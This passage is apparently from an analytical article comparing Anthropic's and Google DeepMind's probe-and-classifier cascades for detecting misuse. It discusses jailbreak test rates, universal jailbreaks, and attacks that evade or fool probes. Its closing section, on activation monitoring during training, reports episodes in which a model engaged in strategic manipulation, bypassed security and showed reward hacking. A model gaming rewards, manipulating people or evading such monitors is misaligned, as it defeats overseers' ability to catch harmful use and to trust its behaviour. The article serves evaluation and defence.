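Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This suggests that the activations contain information that a text-only classifier misses. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, although equal weights worked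 almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of the traffic to the Haiku classifier. The score for an escalated exchange is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic tested the system on production traffic for a month, starting in December 2025, in a *shadow deployment*, a trial in which a system's decisions normally don't affect users. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Some flagged requests may have been harmful, so at most 0.05% of the traffic was harmless but flagged. That rate equals the lower false positive rate in the earlier base-rate example, where most alarms were still false.

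The paper compares four systems. The second column gives each system's cost relative to Anthropic's previous design, and the third gives the number of serious weaknesses testers found per thousand attempts. A weakness counted as serious if one strategy obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative cost (%) | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused (%) |
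|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038 |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050 |

Good evidence shows that the system with a probe uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier for the whole exchange, and one-eighth of the compute of the cascade without a probe. For traffic to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1%.

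The probe did not reduce refusals, though, since the cascade without one refused slightly less traffic. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it had reported for the original classifiers in an earlier paper. Its later implementation of the same approach, listed in the table as the previous design, refused only 0.073%.

The evidence that the probe made the system harder to break is also weak. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, they would have found between one and two on average. Even at the previous design's rate, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and payment rules also differed between rounds, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

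No tester found a *universal jailbreak*, defined here as one strategy that gets the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. This is encouraging but not conclusive. The paid testers also found no universal jailbreak against the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme later found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

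Anthropic also claims in its announcement that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. The tests measured the whole cascade, so they cannot show how much of its resistance came from the probe. McKenzie and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can fool linear probes, although such attacks often require access to the model's weights.

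An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 5.4-fold reduction in compute, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 test queries. Those figures describe that version's main system, the cascade without a probe. In the abstract of the final conference version, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the 40-fold reduction and the 0.05% refusal rate.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

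*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about long prompts. Its probes monitor user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because security professionals ask similar questions for legitimate reasons, and ordinary programming requests can look similar.

The training set contained only 3,175 examples, none of them long. The long test prompts were mostly program code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on prompts that long was possible but 22 times as expensive, so the researchers looked for rules that would carry over from short prompts to long ones.

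The selected probe passes each activation through a small network and then applies attention within windows of 10 tokens. Its output is the highest score from any window. This limits how many ordinary tokens can dilute the signal from a harmful passage, however long the prompt is.

To compare methods with one number, Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) ÷ Σ weights

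The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks in one test set. The researchers set each probe's threshold on separate validation data.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Weighted error (%) |
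|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Maximum-rule probe with 20 scores per token | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 | 38.14 |
| Selected probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Selected design, verdict by maximum rule | 8.12 | 1.73 | 1.85 | 2.50 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
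| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01 | 13.42 | 0.2 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

The results match the simple example closely. The mean and attention probes were useful on short prompts but missed most long attacks. The maximum-rule probe caught every long attack but flagged four-fifths of the harmless long prompts. The moving average, which had worked well in Anthropic's study, caught nearly all long attacks but raised many false alarms.

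In the paper's table, the selected probe design with the maximum rule has an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 3.71% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These figures contradict the statement in the paper's text that this probe outperforms all the language-model classifiers. Elsewhere the paper describes its best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, which is a fairer summary given the wide error bars.

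The printed totals also don't follow from the stated weights. They match the table's error rates if missed attacks are weighted 2 instead of 5. Recalculating with a weight of 5 gives about 3.1% for Flash and 3.6% for the same probe, so Flash has the lower total with either weight.

The selected probe did worse on other kinds of attack, missing 26% of those spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of a set that another model had generated to evade detection. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

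False alarms would also limit the selected probe if used alone. It flagged about 0.7% of short, ordinary programming requests. That is 14 times the share of all traffic that Anthropic's full system flagged, although programming requests probably cause more false alarms than everyday traffic.

A cascade reduces the problem. The Gemini version uses two thresholds on the probe's score s:

- If s is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt counts as harmless.
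- If s is at or above the upper threshold, it counts as an attack.
- In between, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides.

Anthropic's probe can only refer an exchange for further review, while this probe can also flag a prompt by itself when its score is extreme. This reduces the number of calls to the language model, but if an extreme score is wrong, no second check corrects it.

At its best setting, the cascade deferred 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. An appendix gives the figure for this setting as about 3%. The paper reports that a cascade can outperform Flash at about one-fiftieth (2%) of the cost. Deferring 8% of prompts would cost at least 8% of what Flash alone costs, so the larger saving must come from a lower deferral rate. The researchers compared threshold settings on the test data, which favours the cascade, and most of the confidence intervals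 overlap. The evidence is therefore stronger for the large saving than for the small gain in accuracy.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The error rates they report come from prepared test sets, some of which include samples of Google's traffic, so these rates do not measure how often the probes raise alarms in normal use.

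### Watching the model itself

The probes deployed at both companies are used to detect misuse by people. Anthropic's system also checks the model's replies, but for dangerous information rather than for signs that the model is deceiving its user or pursuing a goal of its own. There is little public information about using internal signals to detect either of these behaviors, and most of it concerns training and testing before release.

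The clearest example is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. This one has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

According to *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the card, Anthropic used features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few features, which researchers can try to label. The team picked features for concepts such as deception, distress and *reward hacking* (earning the reward without doing the intended task). An automated system sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and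 filtered them for worrying behaviour.

The companion notes, *White-Box Interpretability*, list the search's findings, including episodes of strategic manipulation and bypassing security. In one case, a feature labelled as guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

This method can help researchers find episodes worth reading, but it does not measure how common misbehaviour is. If the percentile comes from the same transcripts, each feature flags about 1% of them by definition, even if the model behaves perfectly. Estimating the detection rate would require a set of known cases, and the lack of such cases also limits tests of deception probes. A feature's label is also an interpretation, and a feature labelled "guilt" may respond to text about dishonesty even when the model is acting honestly.

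Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the use of internal signals to examine a model before release, whereas a monitor would raise alarms during normal use. It has sections on suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and on comparing the internals of different models.

In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists "internal monitoring" among its current protections against misaligned behaviour and says it hopes to extend the monitoring's coverage. The phrase could equally mean reading activations or watching how the model behaves when Anthropic's own staff use it.
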